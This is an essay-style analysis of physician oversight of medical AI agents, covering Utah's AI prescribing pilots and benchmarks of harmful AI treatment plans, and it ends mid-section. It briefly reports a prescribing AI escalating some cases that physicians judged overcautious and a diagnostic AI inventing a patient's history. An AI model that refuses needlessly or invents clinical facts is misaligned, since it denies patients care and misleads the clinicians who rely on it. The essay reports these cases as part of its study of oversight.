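A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the term to a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error and gave much less attention to the design of the control room or to managers who had ignored earlier trouble with the filters.

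Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Two of the three pilots had flown mostly in Airbus aircraft, where pilots spend more time monitoring than flying. News reports focused on their confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

A physician who signs plans is in a similar position to the Three Mile Island operators when the screen omits the most important fact. Nothing in the heart failure plan showed that the agent had not searched another hospital's records. The rules on responsibility are similar too. American aviation regulations make the pilot in command the "final authority" over the aircraft, and Elish observes that responsibility stayed with pilots as automation took over much of the control. The Federation of State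 Medical Boards wrote in 2024 that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". Ashoo (2026) points out in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that the federation acknowledged in the same policy that physicians may be unable to explain how a system reached its recommendation. The public seems likely to agree with the boards. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins and two co-authors cite research in which people consistently saw physicians as more liable than hospitals, vendors or regulators when AI contributed to a bad outcome.

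But the physician has far more control than the pilots had. Flight 447 hit the water less than five minutes after its sensors froze. A cardiologist with a queue of unsigned orders usually faces no such emergency, could write the plan without help, and can call the patient or refuse to sign.

A commentary by Davy van de Sande and colleagues sets four conditions for meaningful oversight, which can be used to judge how effective this control is. As Duke Health's *Comment* lists them, they are knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. A physician with the power of prior approval has the authority and, in most cases, the ability. The time depends largely on the employer, and much of the knowledge has to come from the developer. A cardiologist who has five minutes to review a plan and spends twenty seconds on it deserves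 a good share of the blame for a missed error. A cardiologist whose hospital assigns 300 plans and allows five hours, or one minute each, is much closer to Elish's operators.

Elish also describes the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. Patients and families sued the manufacturer, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians. The technicians had almost no way of knowing about the fault, and the machine had plainly failed to work as designed.

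The cardiologist who read the plan could not see the missed angioedema, just as the Therac-25's operators could not see its error. But unlike the Therac-25, the agent worked as its developer intended, searching the records it could reach and writing a plan from them. Because nothing malfunctioned, the cardiologist's approval becomes the obvious place to look for a mistake. Elish is writing about public blame, however, and courts may divide legal liability differently.

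### Residents, nurse practitioners and agents

Defenders of prior approval can reply that doctors have always signed for work they did not do. Attending physicians approve the plans of residents (doctors still in specialist training), and many physicians supervise nurse practitioners, without repeating every examination. Vedadi and colleagues had this kind of supervision in mind when they designed AMIE's review screen.

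The comparison holds for the basic arrangement, in which someone drafts a plan and a more experienced person with the authority to change it is responsible for the result. It also shows that an incomplete review can be useful, since a good supervisor checks some things closely and takes others on trust.

A resident's supervisor, however, has better grounds for deciding what to trust. After a few weeks, the supervisor may know that this resident is careful with doses but tends to skip old records. The supervisor has probably made many of the same mistakes. An agent's mistakes can be harder to predict from its other work, because an agent that handles a difficult dose adjustment perfectly might still overlook something a medical student would ask about.

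A resident has also met the patient, and can explain in two minutes what they did, what they are unsure of and what should happen next. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* concludes that clinicians may need similar information about an agent, including what it has done, what it plans to do next and when it escalates. Designers could build such a handover, so this difference between residents and agents may shrink.

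The difference in volume will probably grow. If a resident writes 15 plans a day, five days a week, it takes four residents to write 300 a week. A hospital that put four residents under one physician would treat supervising them as a large part of that physician's job. But it may be tempted to have the physician approve an agent's 300 plans between appointments.

Supervisors must also be able to do the work without help. At the June conference, Toro-Tobon recommended that doctors maintain their ability to reason clinically without technology, so that they have the expertise to audit AI. Residents who spend their training approving agents' plans may never fully acquire that expertise.

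### Whether a weak check is better than none

A hurried physician will still notice some tenfold overdoses. In the invented example, one-minute checks stop three serious errors a week, and patients would be worse off if the clinic dropped the checks and changed nothing else. A critic who wants to remove a weak check has to show that it does harm or takes the place of something better.

Physician approval could do harm if physicians also change plans that were right. A physician who corrects three bad plans but spoils four equally important good ones has made care worse. Citing a meta-analysis of experiments, Medical Economics reports that adding a physician tends to worsen outcomes once AI alone is reliably better at a task. The same reasoning favours keeping physician approval where physicians are still better than the agent at spotting a dangerous plan.

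Physician approval can also make a hospital feel safe, which gives it less reason to pay for better checks such as testing and monitoring. In a *Lancet* viewpoint summarised by Pakenham-Walsh (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human oversight of medical AI works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as real protection. This risk is a good argument against treating approval as the main safeguard, but a much weaker one against having it at all. Toro-Tobon, speaking at a conference, advised trainees to keep heavy human oversight for high-stakes decisions.

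Other critics would mostly keep physicians involved but change what they do and who else is responsible. Lawton and colleagues suggest software that predicts the effect of each treatment but recommends none. For a patient with diabetes, it might show the expected blood results and risk of a heart attack with and without insulin, and the doctor and patient would decide together. This would bring back the thinking that is easy to skip when an order is already written, but it would lose much of the time an agent saves. Abulibdeh and colleagues would shift liability towards the organisations that design and deploy the tools. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* notes that these organisations can use monitoring tools to look for malfunctions at scale, so they may also be better at finding faults.

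W. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, wants hospitals to define the physician's task. Price told Michigan Law that explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from checking its accuracy. Price also points out that a tool meant to replace a scarce eye specialist loses its value if a specialist must confirm every answer. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), in the long term Price wants regulators to test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to audit random samples of its work once it is in use.

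## The case for letting agents act alone within fixed limits

Under Price's long-term proposal, experts would audit samples of an AI's work, so some decisions would take effect before any physician had seen them. There is a case for allowing this now when a decision is routine and easy to reverse and its effects quickly show up in a measurement, because requiring a physician to approve every such decision may harm patients more than it protects them.

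This claim is more modest than Emanuel's prediction that AI will outperform doctors. The agent can be somewhat worse than a doctor at the task, as long as somebody finds and corrects its mistakes before they do much harm.

### Adjusting a blood pressure drug

Informatics leaders at NYU Langone, a health system in New York, give the example of titrating blood pressure drugs, which means changing the dose in steps until the drug has the intended effect.

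Suppose a 58-year-old man takes 5 mg of amlodipine, a common blood pressure tablet, and measures his pressure at home twice a day. Under his clinic's rules, the agent raises the dose to 10 mg, the usual maximum, if his two-week average is above 130/80. If the first number falls below 110, or he reports dizziness, the agent puts him back on 5 mg and tells a nurse. If his average is still above 130/80 on 10 mg, a physician decides what to do next.

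A physician has already picked the drug, and the agent is choosing between two doses of it. The man's readings will show fairly soon whether the change worked, and going back to the lower dose would undo most of its effect.

A clinic can write the trade-off as an inequality. Let $p$ be the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong, $q$ the share of those that a reviewing physician would catch, $H$ the harm from a wrong decision that nobody catches in advance, and $C$ the cost of one review, including any harm from the wait. Prior approval is worth having when

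$$p \cdot q \cdot H > C.$$

In a titration example with invented numbers, an agent proposes a higher dose for 1,000 patients and is wrong about 20 of them. Physicians doing quick checks catch seven of the 20 errors, and each catch spares a patient two weeks on the wrong dose, or 98 days in total. But if approval takes three days on average, the other 980 patients spend 2,940 extra days with their blood pressure too high. A day on too much amlodipine can be worse than a day of raised pressure, since an older patient might faint and break a hip, but it would have to be 30 times as bad for the reviews to be worthwhile, even before counting the physicians' time.

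For the woman with heart failure, the inequality points the other way, because $H$ is enormous and a day's wait adds little to $C$.

Even titration is harder than it looks, because a high reading can have several causes. The man's cuff may be too small for his arm, which raises the reading. Or he may have stopped taking his tablets regularly. If the agent doubles the dose and he then starts taking them every day, his blood pressure could drop sharply. A good doctor would ask about this before changing anything. The agent could also ask, and could check how often he has collected the tablets from the pharmacy, but only if the people who wrote the rule thought to include those checks.

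Physicians already delegate dose changes within fixed limits. Pharmacists and nurses in many clinics adjust blood pressure drugs under a protocol that a physician signed once, and automated insulin pumps change a patient's dose every few minutes. An agent with equivalent authority would be at level A3 on Liu and Liu's scale. An agent that could choose which blood pressure drugs to combine, and in what order, would be closer to A4, and these examples of dose adjustment would not justify letting it act alone.

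Letting agents act alone may also increase the supply of care. The founders of Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions, expect an AI consultation that costs a few dollars today to cost pennies in a few years. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), they write that if AI can safely handle even a fraction of care, the shortage of care becomes an engineering problem. Requiring a physician to approve each case in advance would remove much of this saving, because physicians' time isn't getting cheaper.

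### A licence for software

Somebody has to decide which agents may act alone, and on which tasks. Eric Bressman, an assistant professor at the University of Pennsylvania's medical school, has called for a licensing framework for AI. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that he argued in *Health Affairs* that AI tools increasingly function like human clinicians and that the industry needs common standards for judging when a tool is ready to practise. Medicine adopted such standards for its own members, he wrote, "to protect patients from uneven training and unproven practitioners".

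A doctor's licence depends on exams and a period of supervised work, and a board can take it away. An agent's licence could work similarly. The agent would first pass a test on cases its developer had never seen. It would then work under prior approval for a while, as a resident does. The licence would list the tasks the agent may perform, as a nurse practitioner's scope of practice does in some states, and would lapse if the agent's performance fell.

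A board would have more power over software than over people in one respect, since suspending an agent could stop it in every clinic on the same day. Updates would be harder to handle, because an agent may change after it has passed its test. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns of a related problem she calls "scope creep". According to TechTarget's account of her commentary, once a health system has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may be able to change it significantly without the scrutiny it got at the start. A licence would therefore have to specify which changes require a new test.

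The AMA's November policy opposes licensing AI as a physician, while the Cicero Institute's model bill would create an autonomous AI provider. A licence limited to named tasks falls between the two. It would resemble the AMA's October framework, under which agents earn authority through evidence, but the software and its developer would hold the permission, and it would not depend on a treating physician's direction.

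Utah has started testing autonomous prescribing without creating a licence. It temporarily waives some of its rules for individual companies.

### How Utah's renewal pilot works

Utah's legislature set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it the power to relax specific state rules for a company during a limited trial. In the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the state agreed to take no enforcement action over Doctronic's use of AI to authorise prescription renewals. The pilot began in January 2026.

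The agreement covers 192 drugs, including contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity online and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The software reads the label, then checks Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. If Surescripts shows a more recent prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.

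Doctronic's AI interviews the patient before renewing a prescription. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about other medicines and supplements, allergies, recent illnesses and any blood tests the patient should have had. If the answers fit the guidelines, the AI authorises a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It must escalate any case that falls outside the guidelines, looks clinically complex or contains conflicting information. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that the renewal came from an AI and can send it back to one of Doctronic's doctors.

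The AI may not start a drug, change a treatment plan, renew a controlled substance or go beyond the list. A patient can have only a limited number of renewals before seeing a clinician in person or by telehealth.

The state also agreed not to discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on these renewals, so a doctor's name can appear on a prescription even if the doctor has had no contact with the patient. However, Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI.

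The agreement loosens oversight in three phases. For the first 250 patients, whatever drugs they take, a Utah-licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. A summary by the law firm Dinsmore, *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, instead puts the end of this phase at 250 renewals in each drug class. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after the fact. After that, they check 5–10% of renewals each month, along with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system.

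The choice of threshold makes a large difference. The drug list has nine classes, so Dinsmore's version would put 2,250 renewals under prior approval. With 250 patients who each request one drug, physicians would see an average of 1.3 renewals per drug. Requests will probably cluster around a few popular tablets, so the AI could reach the second phase before a physician has checked any renewals for many of the other drugs.

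The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but gives no pass mark. State officials have since written that the company must demonstrate consistent safety before it moves to the next phase, but the officials would have to judge what counts as consistent.

### The first five months

The state published results in May. For every 100 requests, the AI recommended 72 renewals and escalated the other 28 to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, or about 66 of the 72.

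In the remaining six or seven cases, according to TechTarget, the physician wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result, but did not say that the renewal was wrong. A second physician reviewed these cases and usually thought that the AI had gathered enough. At least one of the two physicians supported 97% of the recommendations, which leaves about two in every 72 that neither would have authorised on the information available.

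Physicians judged 19 of the 28 escalations appropriate and the other nine overcautious. Utah's AI office welcomed that caution in a new system. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If it does, the additional approvals will be cases the AI would previously have escalated, so the 97% figure may not hold for them.

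These percentages come from a small sample. The pilot was still in its first phase, so if the state kept to the agreement's threshold, they cover at most 250 patients, although some patients requested several renewals. If there were 250 requests, for example, the AI would have recommended 180 renewals and escalated 70 cases. Physicians would have agreed with about 164 of the 180 at the first review. Neither physician would have supported about five, so one or two more such cases would noticeably change that percentage.

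The reviewing physicians worked with Doctronic, which has an interest in the result. The state has begun an independent review. The 97% figure comes from having a second physician examine only the renewals that the first had questioned. The second might also have questioned some of the 66 that the first had accepted, but did not see them. The extra review could therefore only raise the agreement rate, so the 91% figure is the better one to use.

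Neither figure measures how often the AI was right. The reviewers judged whether a renewal was appropriate given what the AI had gathered, so any fact it missed would not count against it. They may also have been inclined to accept a recommendation they had already seen. An independent reviewer could test for this by asking physicians to decide the same requests without seeing the AI's answer, preferably with the patient's full chart.

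A progress update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, written about three months after launch, gives some evidence on safety. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians as posing no risk, a minor risk or a minor-to-moderate one. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely. The office had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases, so it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

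Fierce Healthcare reported that after seven months the pilot was still in phase one, with a physician authorising every renewal that Doctronic's AI handled. The best-known American test of autonomous prescribing had therefore produced results only for prescribing with a physician's prior approval. An absence of serious incidents in that phase could mean that the AI makes few dangerous mistakes, or that the physicians stopped them.

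### The licensing board's request to suspend the pilot

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter on 20 April asking the state to suspend the programme immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also disputed that renewals are routine, writing that each one requires a fresh clinical decision about the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who keep renewing without that assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

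The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch, that the AI carries out a comprehensive assessment in every phase, and that the state can cancel the agreement if the company misses its safety benchmarks. Their main reason was that a physician still reviewed every renewal. They invited the board to examine the data with them.

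This is a good answer to the claim that patients were already in danger, but the board's point about reassessment applies mainly to the later phases, when physicians review afterwards or not at all. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) made that objection in May, writing that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

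Mello had already raised other concerns in March. According to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she found little evidence of the system's performance before launch. Doctronic's proposal to the state had cited a company study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Urgent care is mostly for new, short-lived problems, so the study is weak evidence on whether somebody should stay on a heart drug for another 90 days. Mello also criticised the lack of plans for independent evaluation or published results, though the state has since begun to provide both.

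Another of Mello's concerns will remain even if the AI makes no mistakes. Doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring a patient in, and may check other things at the visit. A man who renews his blood pressure tablets by phone for a year may miss an appointment where somebody would have noticed a suspicious mole. The limit on consecutive renewals reduces this risk, as long as the clinician who sees him checks more than the prescription.

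### What the AI cannot see

The most substantial part of the dispute concerns the patient's chart. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed, but it does not reliably show blood results, a new diagnosis, an allergic reaction after a single dose or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require Doctronic to obtain the full record.

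The office defends the pilot by comparing it with how people renew prescriptions now. Covering doctors approve refill requests from a queue, often with little individual review. In most states, including Utah, a pharmacist can supply an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own records. Telehealth doctors routinely renew drugs for patients whose charts they have never seen. Requiring the full chart would hold the AI to a standard that several of these services don't meet.

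The office conceded that the comparison is incomplete. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may have known them for years. Missing results matter most in long-term illness, where a dose may no longer be right if the patient's kidney function or blood pressure has changed since the last visit.

The office considered letting the AI renew a drug only after it had retrieved the patient's record or the patient had accepted a free telehealth visit. It worried that this would shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate it cited. It recommended a milder rule that would require Doctronic to encourage patients to share their records or book the visit, and to record the reason if they declined both.

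The drug list excludes only some of the medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, though part of the office's reasoning was that it excludes them all. It leaves out warfarin and lithium, whose doses depend on regular blood tests. But it includes spironolactone, which can raise potassium, and levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors set by a blood test. The case for doing without the chart is much stronger for an allergy tablet than for either of these.

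The same memo proposes tighter limits for several riskier drugs. The office wanted to remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and the rest of its class. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, the AI would ask about bleeding, signs of a stroke, interacting painkillers and planned surgery, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days, with a physician visit at about day 90 and physician reviews twice a year after that. Patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

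These proposals resemble the triggers that could have caught the heart failure plan's mistake. Somebody has to check each drug on the list for risks that a pharmacy record would not show. The original reviewers removed several risky drugs before launch but left flecainide on the list. Members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns in public, which prompted the new proposals and is a good reason to consult the boards before a pilot starts. Utah's AI office has since set up a joint working group with the medical board.

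The memo also criticises Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. It is hard to argue that an agent is safe enough to act alone while its developer disclaims responsibility for its results.

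### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026, Utah allowed Nolla Health's AI app to issue first prescriptions for acne to adults in the state, from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI cannot prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne. It can choose only from treatment pathways approved in advance, using photographs of the patient's face and the patient's structured answers.

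According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the pilot runs until 5 October 2027 and follows the same sequence as Doctronic's, with smaller numbers and more frequent reviews.

| Form of review | Doctronic: renewals of 192 drugs | Nolla: first prescriptions and refills of topical acne drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
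| Retrospective review | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Daily reviews during a stage of 500 patients |
| Sampling | 5–10% of renewals, checked monthly | A sample, checked weekly |

Nolla reports that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. The figure would be more informative if Nolla described the disagreements, because for a mild cream, a disagreement might be about which of two reasonable products to try first.

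Utah seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic's terms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Nolla (*Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026) bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's authorised outputs. Nolla also had to submit its terms for review before launch. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the company worked with the state's medical board before the pilot began.

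A first prescription demands more of the AI than a renewal because no doctor has already made the diagnosis. The AI might mistake another skin condition for acne, and the cream would then delay the right treatment. In most cases, though, the patient would notice that the cream wasn't working and could stop using it. Mild acne is therefore a sensible place to start, for much the same reasons as blood pressure titration. Utah's waiver covers only state rules, not any federal requirements for such a product.

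### From a renewal to a whole treatment plan

Doctronic's list includes sacubitril/valsartan, the drug that was so dangerous for the woman with heart failure, but renewing it is much safer than starting it. A patient who asks for a renewal has usually taken the tablets for weeks or months, and she would be unlikely to ask for more if they had made her throat swell. Her doctor has also made the diagnosis and chosen the drug and dose. An agent writing her first prescription has none of this evidence.

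A treatment plan also contains many decisions. Suppose it has eight, and the agent makes each one acceptably 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole plan will be acceptable in $0.97^8$, or about 78%, of cases. In practice, errors would probably cluster in the most complicated patients, so more plans might be free of errors, but the flawed ones would tend to be for the patients whom a mistake would harm most. The decisions also affect one another. For example, starting sacubitril/valsartan changes which diuretic dose is safe and how soon the patient needs a potassium test. A renewal pilot that handles one drug at a time tests whether the AI can check for interactions, but not whether it can design a combination.

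Escalation would also be more complicated. Doctronic's AI sends 28% of requests to a physician, who has one question to answer for each. An agent writing a treatment plan that got stuck on the fifth of eight decisions would hand over a half-finished plan, and the physician might have to reconsider the first four.

The pilots in Utah have mostly reported agreement between AI and physicians. For a mild cream or a familiar tablet, agreement may be a reasonable sign of a good decision. It is a weaker sign for a patient with three diseases, since two competent cardiologists might disagree about her plan, and both might miss the same old note in her records. To evaluate an agent that manages such patients, researchers would need to know what happened to the patients over the following months.

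In October, Utah announced several pilots, including one from Expect Fitness, whose AI will design individual exercise and care plans for women receiving pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the new pilots could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. The Expect Fitness pilot had not begun by early October. An exercise plan carries fewer risks than a combination of heart drugs, but ADVOCATE, a federal research programme, aims to build agents that manage cardiovascular disease.

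The Utah pilots are more useful for deciding whether to delegate single steps within a plan. If Doctronic's AI reaches the later phases and performs well there, a clinic could reasonably cite the results as a reason to let a similar agent renew the woman's beta-blocker, but the results would give the clinic very little reason to let the agent choose her next heart drug.

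## How good the plans are before a physician sees them

Before letting an agent choose the woman's next heart drug, a clinic would want to know how often such choices seriously harm patients when nobody checks them. A rate of one in 10,000 would make it hard to justify holding every plan for a physician, while letting agents act alone would be reckless if the rate were one in ten.

The main studies have experts rate the AI's treatment plans rather than measuring this rate directly, because none of them let a plan take effect without a physician. When the system has the relevant facts, specialists now rate the best AI plans about as highly as those of primary care doctors, and sometimes higher. There is much less evidence on whether an agent would find those facts in a real patient's records.

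### Where a plan can go wrong

An agent can go wrong as soon as it starts collecting records, as it did when it never searched the hospital that held the note about the woman's angioedema. Even with every document, it still has to piece them together and resolve any conflicts. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* benchmark tests reasoning over long, fragmented medical records like those that insurance claim reviewers read. The best current model, Claude Fable 5.2, has a pass rate of 43.9%, and GPT-6 Astra has 41.7%. Reviewing a claim is not the same as treating a patient, but both require noticing contradictions between distant pages of a record.

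The agent may then use the wrong version of a guideline. In 2022, the main American heart failure guideline made SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs originally used for diabetes, a standard treatment for patients like this woman. An agent working from the previous edition could leave the drug out and still cite a genuine guideline for everything it did recommend. Access to current documents seems to help. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* found that Gemini 2.5, when given guidelines, agreed with a hospital's cancer specialists more often than MedGemma, a specialised medical model that had nothing to look up. The two models differ in other ways, though, so the guidelines may not explain the whole gap.

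Guideline recommendations that are sensible alone can also clash when a patient has several diseases. Heart failure guidelines favour adding spironolactone for many patients like the woman, but it raises potassium, as sacubitril/valsartan can, and her damaged kidneys are slow to clear potassium. The agent has to decide whether to leave out one of the drugs, lower a dose or test her blood more often.

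Language models sometimes invent facts too. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports that AMIE told a patient that an operation they had already had was in the future. An invented number is harder to spot, especially if the agent uses it to set a dose. The review *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* describes an experiment in which agents built on GPT models got 64% of clinical calculations wrong, but 4.8% when they had calculators designed for each task.

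An omission error can start at any of these stages. The agent may miss a note or a guideline, or it may have everything it needs and still fail to order a follow-up blood test.

### Potentially harmful advice in 100 cases

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark to estimate how often AI advice could harm a patient if a doctor followed it exactly. Its 100 cases come from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent electronically to specialists, ten from each of ten specialties. The team edited the details so that nobody could identify the patients.

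For each case, the team listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a particular test or sending the patient to the emergency department. The lists contained 4,249 actions in all. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action by weighing its benefits against its harms. An AI plan can fail by including a harmful action or by leaving out a needed one. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians gave the action the most extreme rating. A separate AI system matches each plan to the list, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with one another.

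The 2026 results cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems, and the clinical search tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. In a clinic with 300 plans a week, these rates would mean about 9 to 74 plans a week with a potentially severe error.

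In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. She wants to continue, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5's plan was to cancel the dose for now, involve her oncologist and refer her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro's plan was to give the next infusion more slowly, with drugs to prevent another reaction. The Gemini plan is detailed and sounds careful, so a hurried reader might well accept it.

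The benchmark's main score combines precision $P$, the share of a plan's recommendations that the experts consider appropriate, with recall $R$, the share of the appropriate actions that the plan includes:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Both parts of the score weight a severe item 24 times as heavily as a mild one. Nearly all the models had lower recall than precision, so what they recommended was usually right but incomplete. A physician can therefore usually improve the score more by adding missing recommendations than by deleting bad ones. For example, a plan with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.72. Only deleting every bad recommendation would raise the score to 0.75, while only adding every missing one would raise it to about 0.97.

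Wu and colleagues also changed details that should have made no difference, for example by adding an irrelevant item to the patient's history, and every model did worse. Having one AI check another's plan helped if the final reviewer was a strong model. Combinations of models from different companies did better than a model reviewing its own work.

The severe error rates are probably too high in one respect, because the grader is strict and often counts an action as an omission when the plan implies it but doesn't state it. Many of the omissions were of counselling and follow-up, some of which a doctor might supply without thinking about it. The rates are probably too low in another respect, because the team added clarifying information to the cases and the AI did not have to search a record. If the woman with heart failure were a case in the benchmark and her description left out the angioedema,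 the raters would have no reason to mark sacubitril/valsartan as harmful.

The cases are also harder than most, since a primary care doctor asked for help with each one. The team compared the AI systems with a hypothetical doctor who does nothing. Doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, and every AI system did better. For a patient who would otherwise wait months for a specialist, this may be a fairer comparison than comparing the systems with a perfect plan.

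### Agreement with guidelines and doctors

Many other studies score an AI plan by whether it matches a guideline or the doctors' decision. Agreement is easy to count, but the plan for the woman with heart failure matched the guidelines and could have killed her. Guidelines also cover unusual patients in less detail. Hwang, who is building the cancer agents at Vanderbilt, described guidelines to the AACR as "population-level and impersonal". A doctor may be right to depart from a guideline because a patient keeps falling.

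*ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* compared ChatGPT's advice on treatment after surgery with German guidelines in 30 cases. The advice agreed fully in 21 cases, with minor deviations in four and major ones in five. It matched the guidelines for all ten patients with stage I cancer, but for only five of the ten with stage II. The score therefore depends heavily on the mix of patients, and the same model could get an excellent one at a hospital where most patients have stage I cancer.

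Doctors' decisions are an imperfect standard too, because good doctors disagree. If two equally good teams of cancer specialists would choose the same treatment for 80% of patients, an AI that matched one team for 78% might be about as good as the other team. But it might be much worse if the treatments it chose for the remaining patients were dangerous, while the other team's differing choices were just as reasonable as the first team's.

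Agreement rates can also be misleadingly high when specialists choose the same treatment for most patients. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, several models agreed with specialists on roughly 60–70% of decisions about liver, pancreatic and bile duct cancers. The specialists had chosen chemotherapy in 77 of 107 cases, so recommending it for every patient would have matched their choice of treatment type 72% of the time.

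### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which hospitals in several countries tried in the 2010s, is the best-known example of a system judged mainly by its agreement with doctors. It compared a patient's details with American cancer guidelines and the expertise of doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, then sorted treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies of 2,463 patients and counted a match if the doctors' choice was in the "recommended" or "for consideration" group. This test is generous because a system that offers several options has several chances to match.

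In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a review of 26 Watson studies, agreement between Watson and doctors ranged from 23.2% to 95.8%. It was generally lower for older patients, advanced cancers and hospitals that could not easily get the recommended treatments. Agreement also varied within a single hospital. In *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, Watson matched the doctors of a Shanghai hospital in 91% of 250 cases, but in only 72% of those with stage II rectal cancer.

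Some disagreements had little to do with medical reasoning. According to *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, regional guidelines often explained the disagreements in Thailand, while cost was the main reason in one Chinese study. A recommendation is of little use to a doctor if the patient can't afford it or if the doctor had already decided on it.

Clinicians also had reason to doubt Watson's training. In 2018, the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations, and that the system's training had relied on a small number of hypothetical patients. High agreement at some hospitals did not show how bad the recommendations were when clinicians disagreed with them.

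### Language models and tumour boards

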